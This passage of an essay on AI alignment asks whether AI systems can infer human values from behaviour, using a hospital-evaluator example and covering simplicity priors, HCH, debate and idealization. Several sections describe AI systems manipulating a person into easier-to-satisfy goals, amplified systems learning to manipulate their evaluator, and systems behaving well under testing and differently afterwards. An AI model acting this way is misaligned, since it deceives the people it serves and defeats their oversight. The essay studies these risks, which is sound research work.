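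They also show why a system might prefer to manipulate her. Suppose it can achieve 10 units of value by her present standards if it leaves her alone. If it instead persuades her to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, it can achieve 200 units by her new standards and 9 by her old ones. Even if the system assigns only a 1% probability to the new standards being her real ones, persuasion has an expected value of 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91. A small error about which of her responses count can therefore give a system a reason to change her responses.

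### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

Critics have found a gap in the argument about simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann build their strange pairs from a program for the policy, but the shortest such program may work by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function. If so, each strange pair would contain the intended pair plus a few extra symbols, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the intended pair first. For the argument to work, the intended pair has to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Showing that the pair is complex isn't enough, because human behaviour is complex too.

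The critics add that the same construction would work against physics. Someone could take a complete history of the universe and invent strange laws and starting conditions that reproduce it, adding little to the length of the description. Physicists rely on simplicity despite this, so it is hard to see why it shouldn't also be used to infer preferences.

Defenders of the theorem answer that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, which corresponds to predicting a person's policy. Even if every prediction were perfect, the policy would still have to be separated into values and mistakes. The critics reply that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which requires laws. This is a fair reply, but a full policy already covers what the person would do in other circumstances and leaves out only which of those actions would be mistakes.

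The critics are right that the theorem leaves open the possibility they raise. But even if they are also right about the shortest program, the correct answer might be more probable by only a narrow margin. A common way to apply Occam's razor halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs add 3 bits, the reversed pair is one eighth as probable as the correct one. With no other candidates, a system would assign a one in nine chance to the exact reverse of the person's values. A different programming language could make the margin larger or smaller.

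There is also little reason to expect the shortest program for a human being to consist of one planner and one reward function. It might have dozens of interacting parts, including habits, emotions and social instincts. Someone would still have to decide which parts a system should serve and which it should correct. Partly for this reason, even a critic who defends the logic of the simplicity reply doubts that Occam's razor would be enough.

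### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave alike for different reasons, and how they reach their decisions may reveal those reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

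This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else. A brain has no variable names, so an observer would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

One proposal describes how to work out a person's values, given unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The procedure looks for a decision algorithm whose structure matches the causal processes in the person's brain, favouring candidates that describe her behaviour compactly and interpret her charitably. It then gives meaning to the algorithm's parts, starting with sensory states that refer to themselves and building up to things in the outside world. Finally, it identifies the standards she uses to decide what to value, and works out what follows from them. Her biases would have less influence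 than in a simulation of the whole person, because the procedure follows only her reasoning from those standards.

The proposal escapes the theorem in its original form, because the brain contains information that the policy leaves out. An indifferent planner that only lists the evaluator's choices would be a poor match for a brain that compares options before choosing. But the requirement of charity is a normative assumption, because it makes the system prefer interpretations on which the person makes sense. The proposal must also assume that what she implicitly appeals to in reflection outranks what she wants at the moment.

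Another objection is that a system's internal workings may not determine its goal. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a switch. The same strip can keep a room warm if the switch turns on a heater, or cool the room if the switch turns on an air conditioner. Defenders of the brain-based proposal reply that people, unlike thermostats, reason about the causes of their sensations, and that this reasoning connects their thoughts to the outside world. They may be right, but nobody can test the full procedure because it requires a complete causal model of a brain.

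### Modest assumptions

Developers may need only much weaker assumptions, such as that people's regrets are usually accurate. If the evaluator chooses plan A and later says she knew at the time that it was the wrong decision, an observer can then treat the choice as a mistake. This would rule out many strange pairs, including the one in which she never errs. But her statement of regret is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could produce it too, so it is evidence of a mistake only if the observer assumes that regret is reliable.

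*Normative assumptions* uses three versions of an experiment to show how much people rely on such premises. In the first, a shopper hears a random low number and then offers less for a product. In the second, the shopper offers less after the seller insults them. In the third, the seller insults the shopper while the whole world watches. The change in behaviour could be the same each time, but most people would call the effect of the number a bias and the response to a public insult reasonable, with the private insult somewhere in between. Their judgments depend on a view about what should matter to a shopper, which the shopper's offer alone doesn't reveal.

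A system that already understands human concepts might need very little instruction. A developer could tell it to treat a body of psychological research as roughly true, including the finding that anchoring on random numbers is a bias. This seems a promising way to handle errors that nearly everyone recognizes, but it is less useful for the third weight. Psychologists could measure how far an afternoon with a dying patient's daughter raises the evaluator's weight, but the measurement wouldn't show whether the visit distorted or improved the evaluator's judgment.

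Another approach assumes that people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone gradually learn to act well by a fixed reward function, rather than someone who does so from the start. The observer can recover only an approximation of that function, such as one that predicts the same best behaviour. The assumption suits a commuter, who finds out each morning whether the new route was faster. The hospital evaluator gets no such correction, since nothing that happens after she chooses plan B will show her that her weight for closeness was too high.

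### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Some apparent mistakes come from false beliefs. In an earlier example, an evaluator whose weight *w* was 0.5 chose plan B because someone had told her that plan A scored 8 on lives saved, when it really scored 10. An observer who assumed she knew the real score would conclude that *w* was above 0.875. An observer who knew what she believed would compare 17 + 8*w* with 20 and conclude only that *w* was above 0.375, which is correct.

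Beliefs about the future matter in the same way. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an action's value can change with assumptions about how a partner will respond, even if preferences stay fixed. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, which includes both the rewards the agent assigns and its beliefs about how the world works.

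This problem is pressing in oversight, where the evaluator often sees only a report or a recording of what an AI system did. A developer can model the evaluator's beliefs about the system's behaviour as a list of numbers, *b*, for how strongly she thinks each relevant feature is present, and her values as a list of weights, *r*, one for each feature. Her rating is *b*·*r*, the sum of each number in *b* times its weight. If the actual behaviour has features *f*, its value by her standards is *f*·*r*, which may differ from her rating.

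A developer who knows both the evaluator's beliefs and her ratings can try to solve for the weights she gives to features of the system's behaviour. The developer can't distinguish between two sets of weights that give the same rating to everything the evaluator might believe. The value of the system's behaviour is still unambiguous if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator at some point believes have occurred. The value of the real behaviour is then the same weighted sum of her ratings for those combinations.

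Suppose the evaluator's reports leave out closeness, and she assumes that each plan's score for closeness equals its score for waiting time. If the developer knows that lives saved have a weight of 2, he might learn from her ratings that the other two weights add up to 2, but not what each one is. If both are 1, plan B is rated higher, by 25 to 24. If waiting time has a weight of 2 and closeness has none, plan A is rated higher, by 28 to 22. The developer could work out both weights from her rating of one more report, provided she believed that it described a plan with different scores for waiting time and closeness. For instance, if she thought a plan scored 6, 5 and 8 and rated it 25, both weights would have to be 1. Her belief about that plan could be false, as long as the developer knew what she believed.

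The developer must make several assumptions to infer the evaluator's values this way. The list of features must include everything the evaluator cares about, and her values must be a weighted sum of those features. The developer must also know what she believes after each observation, which can't be inferred from her ratings alone. Most importantly, she must rate what she believes to be true according to her values. This is an assumption about her planner. If the developer assumed instead that she always rated things backwards, the same equations would give every weight the opposite sign. Modelling her beliefs can therefore correct for errors of fact, but it still relies on a normative assumption about how she turns values into ratings.

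### Hidden values and missing values

The theorem assumes that a person has a reward function and shows that her behaviour can't identify it. It therefore can't show that she has no values.

Two hypothetical evaluators, Ruth and Irene, would give the same answer to every question in every setting. Each would give closeness a weight of 1.5 after an afternoon with the dying patient's daughter and 0.5 after an afternoon with the mortality figures. Ruth has a weight of 0.5, which grief temporarily leads her to overstate. Irene has no weight beyond the answers she gives in each setting. Because their answers always match, their behaviour cannot reveal that Ruth has a weight of 0.5 and Irene has none.

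If a system assumes that grief distorts judgment, it will give both women a weight of 0.5. That weight is correct for Ruth, but Irene did not already have it, so the system will have chosen it for her, perhaps defensibly. Asking more questions won't help, because the two women answer every question alike, including questions about what they regret. Any evidence of the difference would have to come from another source, such as the structure of their brains.

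Some people would deny that Ruth and Irene differ at all. They think planners and reward functions are useful for interpreting a person, but that no fact makes one interpretation the true one. On this view, normative assumptions always help to decide what counts as someone's values, and never uncover a value hidden behind her behaviour. *Normative assumptions* tends towards this view. It describes human values as "inconsistent and underdefined" and predicts that different people and cultures will settle the inconsistencies differently. Christiano allows that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined".

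The distinction affects what a cautious system should do. Suppose it gives equal probability to weights of 0.5 and 1.5 for Ruth. The expected total for plan B is then 17 + 8 × 1, or 25, which beats plan A's 24. This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, and learning more about Ruth could improve on it by showing that her weight is 0.5, which would make plan A better. For Irene, the same calculation counts the two afternoons equally. She has no true weight to be uncertain about, so the equal split needs some other justification.

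## Proposals for computing what the evaluator would judge

A developer who had to act for both Ruth and Irene could stop trying to tell them apart and define each woman's weight as the number that a chosen procedure would produce. Even Irene would then have a weight, and the developer could use computing power to predict it. Researchers have proposed several such procedures, some of which assume a person with a complete set of preferences, while others assume little more than a person who thinks carefully.

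### A simulated person with unlimited time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI system a goal by describing how to find it instead of stating it. *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the author would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI system then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The author thinks some utility function probably describes these preferences already, although it is unknown and may have no simple description. If so, reflection would reveal a weight that already existed.

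Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition exact. His short online summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion beneath it explain the main steps. The definition starts from detailed images of one person's brain and picks out a mathematical model that explains them. It places the modelled person at a computer with unlimited computing power, where she can work for as long as she likes and create simulated colleagues. At the end she enters a number, and the real AI system's goal is to make that number as high as possible. She can simulate the AI system, so she can base the number on how well it behaves.

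The AI system would only have to reason about what the person would probably enter, without anyone running this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to compute.

The simulated hospital evaluator could spend a thousand years considering how much weight to give closeness to family, and whatever weight she reached would count as hers. She wouldn't need to have one at the start, so the definition would work for Irene as well as for Ruth. But she would need habits of thought that lead to acceptable conclusions, and one commenter pointed out that a village fool presumably wouldn't have them. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI. He called it the first precise goal, as far as he knew, to pass a "not terrible" bar,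 meaning that pursuing it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He thought that, with catastrophe threatening, it was better to concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

So much time could change her. One commenter imagined spending a lifetime in a box with a single moral question and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could use the computer to create pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, but he agreed that her values might change in other ways. For example, she would soon realize that she was hypothetical, which might change how much she thinks hypothetical people matter. Other commenters worried that her first choices about her surroundings would affect all her later ones, and that nobody could found a society while keeping their own values from drifting.

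Another objection is that the AI system might be unable to work out anything useful from the definition. Suppose the developer replaced the brain images with a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the images. The definition would still pick out the same person, but a system with only the hash couldn't use it to work out that she would object to torture. One reply is that the system could ask living people or borrow their understanding of one another. That seems sensible, but the system would then depend on ordinary evidence about people, with the limits already described.

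The definition also depends on choices about how to model the person, which are normative assumptions even if they look like engineering. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes its author less charitable and less able to think clearly. That seems a good reason to leave hunger out of the simulation, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others. Perhaps the simulated person should get hungry but make no decisions until she has eaten. Choosing whose brain to model and how long to run the simulation also requires normative assumptions.

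They would matter less if nearly all careful reflection reached the same conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says the true utility function might stand out so clearly that almost anyone would eventually find it, but considers this too uncertain to stake the future on. The hospital decision requires less agreement, since any weight above 0.875 favours plan B.

### A person who consults copies of herself

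*Humans Consulting HCH* describes a different procedure, in which a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how she would answer any question she puts to it. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for the title.

In a finite version of HCH, HCH₀ is the evaluator answering a question unaided. HCH₁ is the evaluator answering when she can ask HCH₀ further questions, HCH₂ is the evaluator answering when she can ask HCH₁, and so on. If every copy that can ask questions asks ten, HCH₆ involves 1,111,111 copies of her. HCH is the ideal that Christiano's method of training through decomposition is meant to approximate.

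Each copy could work for an hour and pass on an answer, so none would have to spend centuries alone. The hope is that together they would do as well as one person thinking for a very long time. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls the procedure "pretty problematic", but also the best precisely specified model for now of "a human's enlightened judgment".

HCH relies on how the evaluator is disposed to ask and answer small questions. If she knows how to check a forecast or add a column of figures, a large enough group of copies of her can check thousands of forecasts and add up the results. To recover a value this way, she must also be able to divide a value question into parts, and the answers she gives to those parts in a short sitting must deserve trust.

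### Splitting up the hospital question

The hospital question might divide like this:

- Which plan is better?
  - How does each plan score?
    - How many lives will it save? (factual)
    - How long will patients wait? (factual)
    - How close will patients stay to their families? (factual)
  - How much should each score count?
    - How much do lives count against waiting time? (value)
    - How much does closeness count against waiting time? (value)
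  - How should the scores and weights combine? (value)

The factual questions can be divided much further, into forecasts for each ward and each illness. The copies could also find ways to check one another's answers. But even the factual questions rest on some choices about value, such as whether saving a life at 90 counts as much on the scale as saving one at 9.

The last question is easy to miss because it looks like arithmetic. When weighted scores are added, a large enough gain in closeness can make up for any loss of life. Someone who thinks that lives come first, and that the other criteria only break ties, would choose plan A, which scores 10 on lives to plan B's 6. But plan A scores 0 on closeness, so it would be rejected by anyone who thinks no hospital should cut patients off from their families completely. These two people can agree on every score and make no arithmetic mistakes,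 and the weight given to closeness doesn't affect either choice.

Suppose the evaluator does accept weighted sums. To find *w*, one copy asks how many points of waiting time she would give up, across the whole hospital, for one point of closeness. She thinks about the total number of patients and answers 0.5.

Another copy divides the same question by type of patient. The evaluator would give up 4 points of waiting time for one point of closeness when patients are dying, 3 when they are children and 1 for everyone else. If dying patients and children each make up a tenth of all patients, the average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.5.

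Both methods cover every patient and seem reasonable, but the choice of subquestions reverses the ranking of the plans. Plan A totals 24, while plan B totals 21 with the first method and 29 with the second.

On the extraction view, at least one method gave a wrong result. The evaluator may have forgotten the dying patients when she considered the hospital as a whole, or vivid cases may have led her to exaggerate. If she saw both results, she might notice the mistake and correct it. But she might also find that each number seems right when she thinks about the question using the method that produced it. A further copy could ask which method to trust, but that is another value question, and she might answer it differently depending on how the copy divided it.

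HCH doesn't have to return a single number. Christiano expects its representations of value to include statements about what a person mostly cares about in a certain kind of situation, and what might change that. The copies could report that Irene gives closeness a weight of 0.5 when she considers the hospital as a whole and 1.5 when she considers types of patient. This would describe her more accurately than either number alone, although somebody would still have to choose a plan.

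*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's training method, argues that such a choice will often be arbitrary because human preferences are "underdefined, contradictory, and manipulable". The person at the top will settle the contradictions according to what she happens to endorse or remember at the time. If she values friendship but never says in enough detail what it involves, the system might preserve only an empty ritual.

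According to the critique, a copy may also be unable to answer a small question without knowing the larger one. A driver taking someone to an important meeting might reasonably accept the risk of hitting a pigeon, unless it is the last male passenger pigeon. Similarly, the weight of closeness might depend on how many patients are dying and what the hospital would otherwise do for them. Giving every copy the whole context would lose much of the advantage of dividing the question, but without that context a copy might supply a weight that the evaluator wouldn't accept for this decision.

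The helpers can also influence the evaluator. She can't read every forecast herself, so she relies on their summaries, and even a truthful summary can push her towards one weight. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose she asks several AI systems for plans and stops when she sees one she likes. The next system, trained to reproduce this process, learns to find plans she will accept quickly. After a few more rounds, the systems might become very good at manipulating her. This is a thought experiment, but the incentive it describes seems real.

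One reply to the critique is that the systems should aim for corrigibility, which here means trying to be helpful while keeping the user in control. They might manage this even with a somewhat mistaken idea of her values, as long as they didn't try to stop her from correcting it. The commenter who proposed this admitted that the advantage might be illusory, and that it depends on the person at the top also wanting to keep the user in control. If the approach worked, a system that found weights of 0.5 and 1.5 could tell the evaluator and wait for her decision. This would avoid imposing a value on her, but it wouldn't recover one. Christiano accepts that a world relying on his method might progress more slowly in morality than in other fields, because nobody had found a way to automate moral progress.

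### Removing bias, ignorance and limits on thinking

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell aim for the answer a person would give without biases, ignorance or limits on thinking. This would help Ruth by removing the effect of her grief, but in Irene's case someone would first have to decide whether grief is a bias.

Irving and Askell doubt that this target is well defined, partly because of how people make moral judgments. Many areas of the brain contribute to these judgments, and reasoning plays only a "restricted but significant role". If so, better reasoning might leave much of a judgment unchanged, or produce one that the person wouldn't recognize as her own.

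Irving and Askell also expect that even people who had reached reflective equilibrium would disagree about what is good, and that some uncertainty about values would remain. They would still count an AI system as aligned if it recognized what it didn't know and chose an action that worked out however the uncertainty was resolved. They believe that for long-term safety a system can usually do nothing and wait for people to deliberate further, unlike a driver whose brakes fail, who has to swerve left or right at once.

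If the evaluator's weight might be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the system should wait under this advice. But waiting leaves the hospital's present arrangement in place, which also has consequences for lives, waiting time and closeness. The unsettled weight partly determines whether those consequences are acceptable.

Debate is meant to approximate Irving and Askell's target by showing the judge arguments she couldn't have found alone. They describe it as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out her bias could reach less biased verdicts, because an honest debater has a reason to point it out. But if she enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed, the debaters would learn to confirm them, and she could end up more biased than before. This suggests that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

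Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition". Debate might neither clearly work nor clearly fail across a wide range of judges' ability, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The hospital evaluator, for example, could be an excellent judge of forecasts but a poor judge of arguments about family.

Irving and Askell hope to find or train exceptional judges, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did with forecasters. His Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. Tetlock could check forecasts against what happened, but Irving and Askell would have to choose their judges on questions with known answers and then trust them on questions whose answers aren't known.

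A partial check is sometimes possible. In an experiment that Irving and Askell cite, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that otherwise identical applicants received different responses depending on whether their names sounded White or African American. We can tell that names shouldn't matter without knowing which applicants an employer should hire. Irving and Askell suggest testing whether debate reduces such an effect. In the hospital case, a similar test could check whether the evaluator's weight depends on which plan she read about first. This test would catch some obvious errors, but an evaluator who always said 0.5 and one who always said 1.5 would both pass.

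### Paying for information that survives scrutiny

Another approach is to reward AI systems for telling the evaluator what she needs to know. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses "extrapolated volition" to mean what a person would choose if she had all of the AI system's knowledge. The difficulty is that the evaluator has to judge whether a piece of information is valuable, and she may need more information to do so.

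In their main example, a forecaster initially gives an event a probability of 0.1. A seller tells her a fact that raises her estimate to 0.4, but withholds a second fact that would lower it to 0.2. The first fact might be a persuasive claim, and the second might be context that weakens it.

Suppose the forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If the event happens, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 gains her 2 bits, while moving from 0.1 to 0.2 gains only 1, so the seller who stops after the first fact looks more helpful. Averaging over whether the event happens gives the same ranking. After the first fact alone, she expects to have gained 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9), or about 0.45 bits, compared with only about 0.06 after both facts.

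One remedy is to wait until all the information is in before paying anyone. Under Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's marginal value mechanism, a series of AI systems speak in turn, and the evaluator notes what she would do after each message. When no system has more to add, she uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each message improved her decision. If the facts are free, the system that moved her from 0.1 to 0.4 now loses about 0.07 bits because, judged by the final probability of 0.2, she would have done better to stay at 0.1. The system that moved her from 0.4 to 0.2 gains about 0.13 bits. A system that expects another to correct it therefore has a reason to provide the context first.

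They also propose a protocol for buying information, in which the buyer's AI agent can buy further information about what is on offer. The protocol keeps everything the agent has bought available for later decisions, because otherwise the buyer may choose badly. Suppose she can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. She learns that legumes are toxic, and her agent learns that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the second fact only to decide whether the warning is worth buying, then forgets it, she will eat the rice, although boiled legumes would be better for her.

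The marginal value mechanism can still fail when the truth takes a lot of effort to defend. Suppose the best message has an easy but misleading rebuttal, and answering that rebuttal would take 100 units of effort. No system will give the message, because another would rebut it and none would make the effort to defend it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their mechanism falls short of their ideal, and hope to prove a limit on how far short it can fall.

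The person in this model lacks only facts, so even a perfect mechanism would recover only a choice that followed from a utility function already in the model. The function assigns a payoff to each option in each possible state of the world. Messages change the probabilities of those states but not the function. In the hospital case, the AI systems could correct the score for lives saved or point out a forgotten group of patients, but the model would have to include the weights from the start.

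A developer could add the evaluator's own weight to the list of things she is uncertain about. Ruth could then learn something about herself from a message, for example that she gave closeness a weight of 0.5 before her grief. But Irene has no weight to learn about. Suppose her answer depended on which afternoon came last. If she met the dying patient's daughter and then saw the mortality figures, she would end with 0.5 and judge that the meeting had misled her. In the opposite order, she would end with 1.5 and judge that the figures had misled her. The forecaster, by contrast, would reach 0.2 whichever fact she heard first.

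### Asking people or predicting them

Several of the Google DeepMind researchers who combined human and AI ratings of factual sentences have also discussed whether AI systems could replace people as judges of human values. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described humans as "definitionally accurate" about their own values. A commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts. They may even answer a question and then, when asked about their answer, say that another method of deciding would be better. This would be a paradox if people were always accurate.

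In reply, Bridgers and colleagues distinguished two meanings of accuracy. People can be wrong about their own values, or about what those values imply, when they are short of time or lack expertise. But a value that no human holds isn't a human value, they argued, and an AI system's action isn't in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They agreed that "accuracy" might be a misleading word, and suggested saying instead that humans are by definition the source of information about human values.

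This claim is modest and plausible, but it doesn't determine the third weight. It would rule out a weight that nobody could accept after careful thought. The evaluator might still accept 0.5 after one careful discussion and 1.5 after another, and both weights would have a human source.

Bridgers and colleagues propose improving people's answers through deliberation, incentives to think carefully, and AI assistance to counter biases and find common ground. They imagine a group writing a constitution for an AI system. The group first discusses a series of questions, and an AI system turns the answers into a draft, with examples of what the draft would mean in practice. The group then criticizes the draft, which may bring out exceptions nobody had mentioned. The AI system revises it, but can also point out when a criticism contradicts something the group said earlier.

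The commenter doubted that making people more accurate was the right aim. Snap judgments might be an important part of being human rather than errors to remove. If someone's conclusions depend on what she happened to read or how someone framed an argument, it is also unclear what a single measure of accuracy would measure. The commenter would rather have AI systems learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistencies and disagreements.

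The commenter also argued that a sufficiently capable AI system might not need the group to meet. The group is a physical system, so the AI system could predict the group's verdict on a proposal and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, a meeting would add nothing and might even be harmful, since an AI system can manipulate real people more easily than a calculation that is part of its own decision-making.

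Bridgers and colleagues ask how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate, or that the AI system had learned a suitably robust notion of values. They think people would have to check, and keep checking as their values changed. An AI system might also behave well during testing and differently afterwards. They accept that people could be less involved once there was good evidence of accuracy, but they are reluctant to let an AI system overrule human disagreement on the grounds that it supposedly knows best.

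They seem right that checks are needed, and the commenter seems right that prediction could eventually replace many meetings. But a prediction has to be about a particular meeting, with its own members, briefing papers and time limits. The hospital's committee might choose 0.5 if it read the mortality figures first and 1.5 if it met the families first, and predicting both results correctly wouldn't show which meeting should decide. A robust notion of values might involve averaging the two results or staying neutral between them, but either would also be a choice about how to treat the disagreement.

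### Learning how to correct the answers

A developer could have the AI system learn such choices instead of fixing them in advance. One proposal would teach a system norms at every level. The first level covers the person's values, the next covers norms for inferring those values from what she says and does, and the one above that covers norms for judging methods of inference. The system stays uncertain at every level, and people can correct it at any of them.

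The hospital evaluator might begin by telling the system to use whatever weight she gives. Later she notices that she gives higher weights after visiting dying patients, so she tells it to disregard answers from those days. Then she reconsiders, because the visits also taught her about how people die, and asks the system to discount the effect of exhaustion but keep the effect of what she learned. Each correction is a normative assumption, but she supplies it herself and can withdraw it.

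Definitions based on long reflection or on HCH can serve as rough first attempts in this process. People could point out that someone who thought for a thousand years might go mad, and discuss what going mad would involve. No definition would be final, but the hope is that the system's reasoning would eventually be close enough to what people would want that this would no longer matter.

Under this proposal, the evaluator's corrections are new information, so they can resolve questions that her earlier answers left open. The proposal also expects less of her than the others do, since she needs only some ability to recognize when a judgment or method has gone wrong. It has difficulty when she lacks that ability. Irene may have no view on whether an afternoon with the daughter improves her judgment or distorts it, or on how to decide. Adding levels would then give her more questions to answer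 without making any particular weight hers.

A critic of the proposal argued that a system needs some fixed rules to learn at all, but that if it can change any rule, only physics limits where it might end up. The reply was that the system is like a programmable computer, whose hardware stays the same while its programs can do almost anything. Even then, the developer has to choose the hardware, and that choice determines some of the ways the evaluator's corrections can change the system's idea of her values.

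## Philosophical arguments on whether idealization finds or makes values

Philosophers used idealization to say what is good for a person long before anyone thought of computing the result. They disagree about whether better conditions reveal what she already valued or give her new values.

### Being wrong about what one values

The case for the extraction view starts from the fact that people can be wrong about what they value. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers a simple relativism on which something is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. If that were true, no moral view could be mistaken, however arbitrary, and reflection couldn't improve it. That doesn't seem to be how people think. A hospital evaluator who wonders whether closeness to family should matter more isn't just asking how much it matters to her now.

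A person's present desires can also be a poor guide to what benefits them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he would love pineapple if he tried it but has no desire to try it. Eating it would still be good for him.

Reflection also often feels like discovery. In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, Kirwin (2023) describes coming to like Rothko's paintings. It seemed to her that they had always had a strange depth, which she had been unable to see. Other changes feel like losses. Kirwin enjoyed foreign art-house films in her twenties but now watches crime series, and she thinks she has lost some of her ability to appreciate something good. Such losses count against the suspicion that people are simply impressed by whatever they like now, because every change would then look like progress.

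This is fair evidence that people treat values as something they can get right or wrong. It is weaker evidence that the value was in the person all along, and Kirwin herself places it in the painting. A newly acquired value might also feel discovered, since people who become convinced that something matters tend to think they used to overlook it.

### Eight mistakes and only one about means

People who deny that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes can still accept that a person can be mistaken about what is valuable. According to idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after a suitable procedure, such as learning all the relevant facts. A realist might agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, but would say that she would value them because they are valuable independently of her attitudes.

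A philosopher who had long treated idealizing subjectivism as a best guess gives eight cases where a person's current attitude seems open to correction.

| | Present attitude | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy to be happy | Learning that the puppy is a robot with no feelings |
| Betty | Cares passionately about a cause | Learning that she really wants to impress a friend |
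| Cindy | Wants to raise people's average well-being | Seeing what else this principle implies |
| Denny | Would rather buy a piano than give $10,000 to a malaria charity | Vividly imagining the lives at stake |
| Ernesto | Can't bear to cut off his trapped hand, though he will otherwise die | Thinking about it calmly |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Seeing that she would pay to trade tickets in a circle |
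| Giovanni | Thinks he must save a drowning child at the cost of his suit, may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ | Noticing that these beliefs conflict |
| Harriet | Wants a colleague to suffer | Siding with her own wish not to want this |

Only Alfred is simply mistaken about means. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, and taking a robot to the park doesn't achieve that. Information corrects his plan without changing his goal.

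The other cases need more than information. Francene has to give up one of her three preferences, and logic doesn't say which. Depending on what she drops, any of the three cities could come first. Giovanni would give up his belief that the two cases don't differ, but someone else with the same three beliefs might keep that one and start giving money to distant children. Betty would have to decide that a wish to impress a friend discredits the cause it led her to. (Plenty of lasting commitments must have begun that way.)

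An evaluator who has the wrong score for lives saved is in Alfred's position, and hardly anyone would object to correcting her. Much of the appeal of idealization comes from cases like his. That appeal doesn't extend to an evaluator who has every score and must decide whether the afternoon with the dying patient's daughter should change the weight she assigns.

### Goals that an observer could read

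If a paperclip-making robot's goal were stored in a single entry in its program, engineers could make the robot far more intelligent, check that the entry hadn't changed, and know that they had preserved its goal. But they wouldn't need to idealize the robot to learn what it valued, because they could read the entry.

People don't seem to have a definite set of values to begin with. Their beliefs, desires, habits and principles blend together and often conflict. Idealizing subjectivists want a procedure that turns these into a coherent set of values, which then count as the person's own because the procedure produced them. Nobody can require the procedure to preserve the person's values, since no definite set exists before it runs, and nobody can choose a procedure for its accuracy, because on this view the procedure is what makes an answer right.

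Some idealization procedures are clearly unacceptable. Thorough enough brainwashing, for example, could make eating bricks a person's main ambition. Subjectivists therefore have to explain what makes other procedures better.

The contrast with the robot depends on a claim about human psychology that not everyone accepts. The proposal to look for a person's standards in her brain's structure assumes that she has something fairly like the robot's entry. A good procedure for Ruth brings out the weight her grief hides, whereas Irene has no such weight for a procedure to preserve.

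### What could make one procedure the right one

A subjectivist might choose the idealization procedure without appealing to the person's attitudes. The most appealing candidate is full information. Someone who knew everything couldn't have overlooked any fact about the world, so whatever she still had to decide would really be up to her.

A fully informed version of the human evaluator would hardly resemble her, and might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose it wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns, and the best explanation it can offer is that this is a bit like happiness. It calls the alternative, a world of happy puppies, a terrible mistake. Although this being developed from her step by step, it isn't obvious that its verdict settles what is good by her standards. Similarly, few people deciding whether to euthanize an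 old dog would ask what the dog would want if it knew everything.

Knowing all the facts may also leave the question open. Many subjectivists agree with David Hume that people can't work out from the facts alone what to want for its own sake. If so, Irene could know everything about both afternoons and still have to decide how much weight to give each, and the order in which she learned things might affect her decision.

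Further conditions would narrow the outcomes, but choosing them tends to require value judgments. A subjectivist who asks what she would want when calm has to explain why calm is better than anger. Reflective equilibrium requires someone to decide how to balance general principles against particular judgments. One suggestion is to use whatever balance works in science, where results can show who was right. But if simple theories do well in physics because the physical world is simple, their success is no reason to prefer simple values when there is no independent truth about values.

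Alternatively, the person's actual attitudes could determine the procedure. If she trusts her calm judgments more than her angry ones, calm is the right condition for her. This at least explains why she should care about the result. Defenders of this view sometimes suppose that people are already committed to some way of working out their values, which a computer would only have to carry out.

Few people have such a definite plan. Irene's views about how to reflect might depend on the weather or on the last book she read, and so might her views about which of those views to trust. She might also want incompatible things from reflection. She can't solve these problems by reflecting in the best way, just as a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the disagreement by voting under the best rules.

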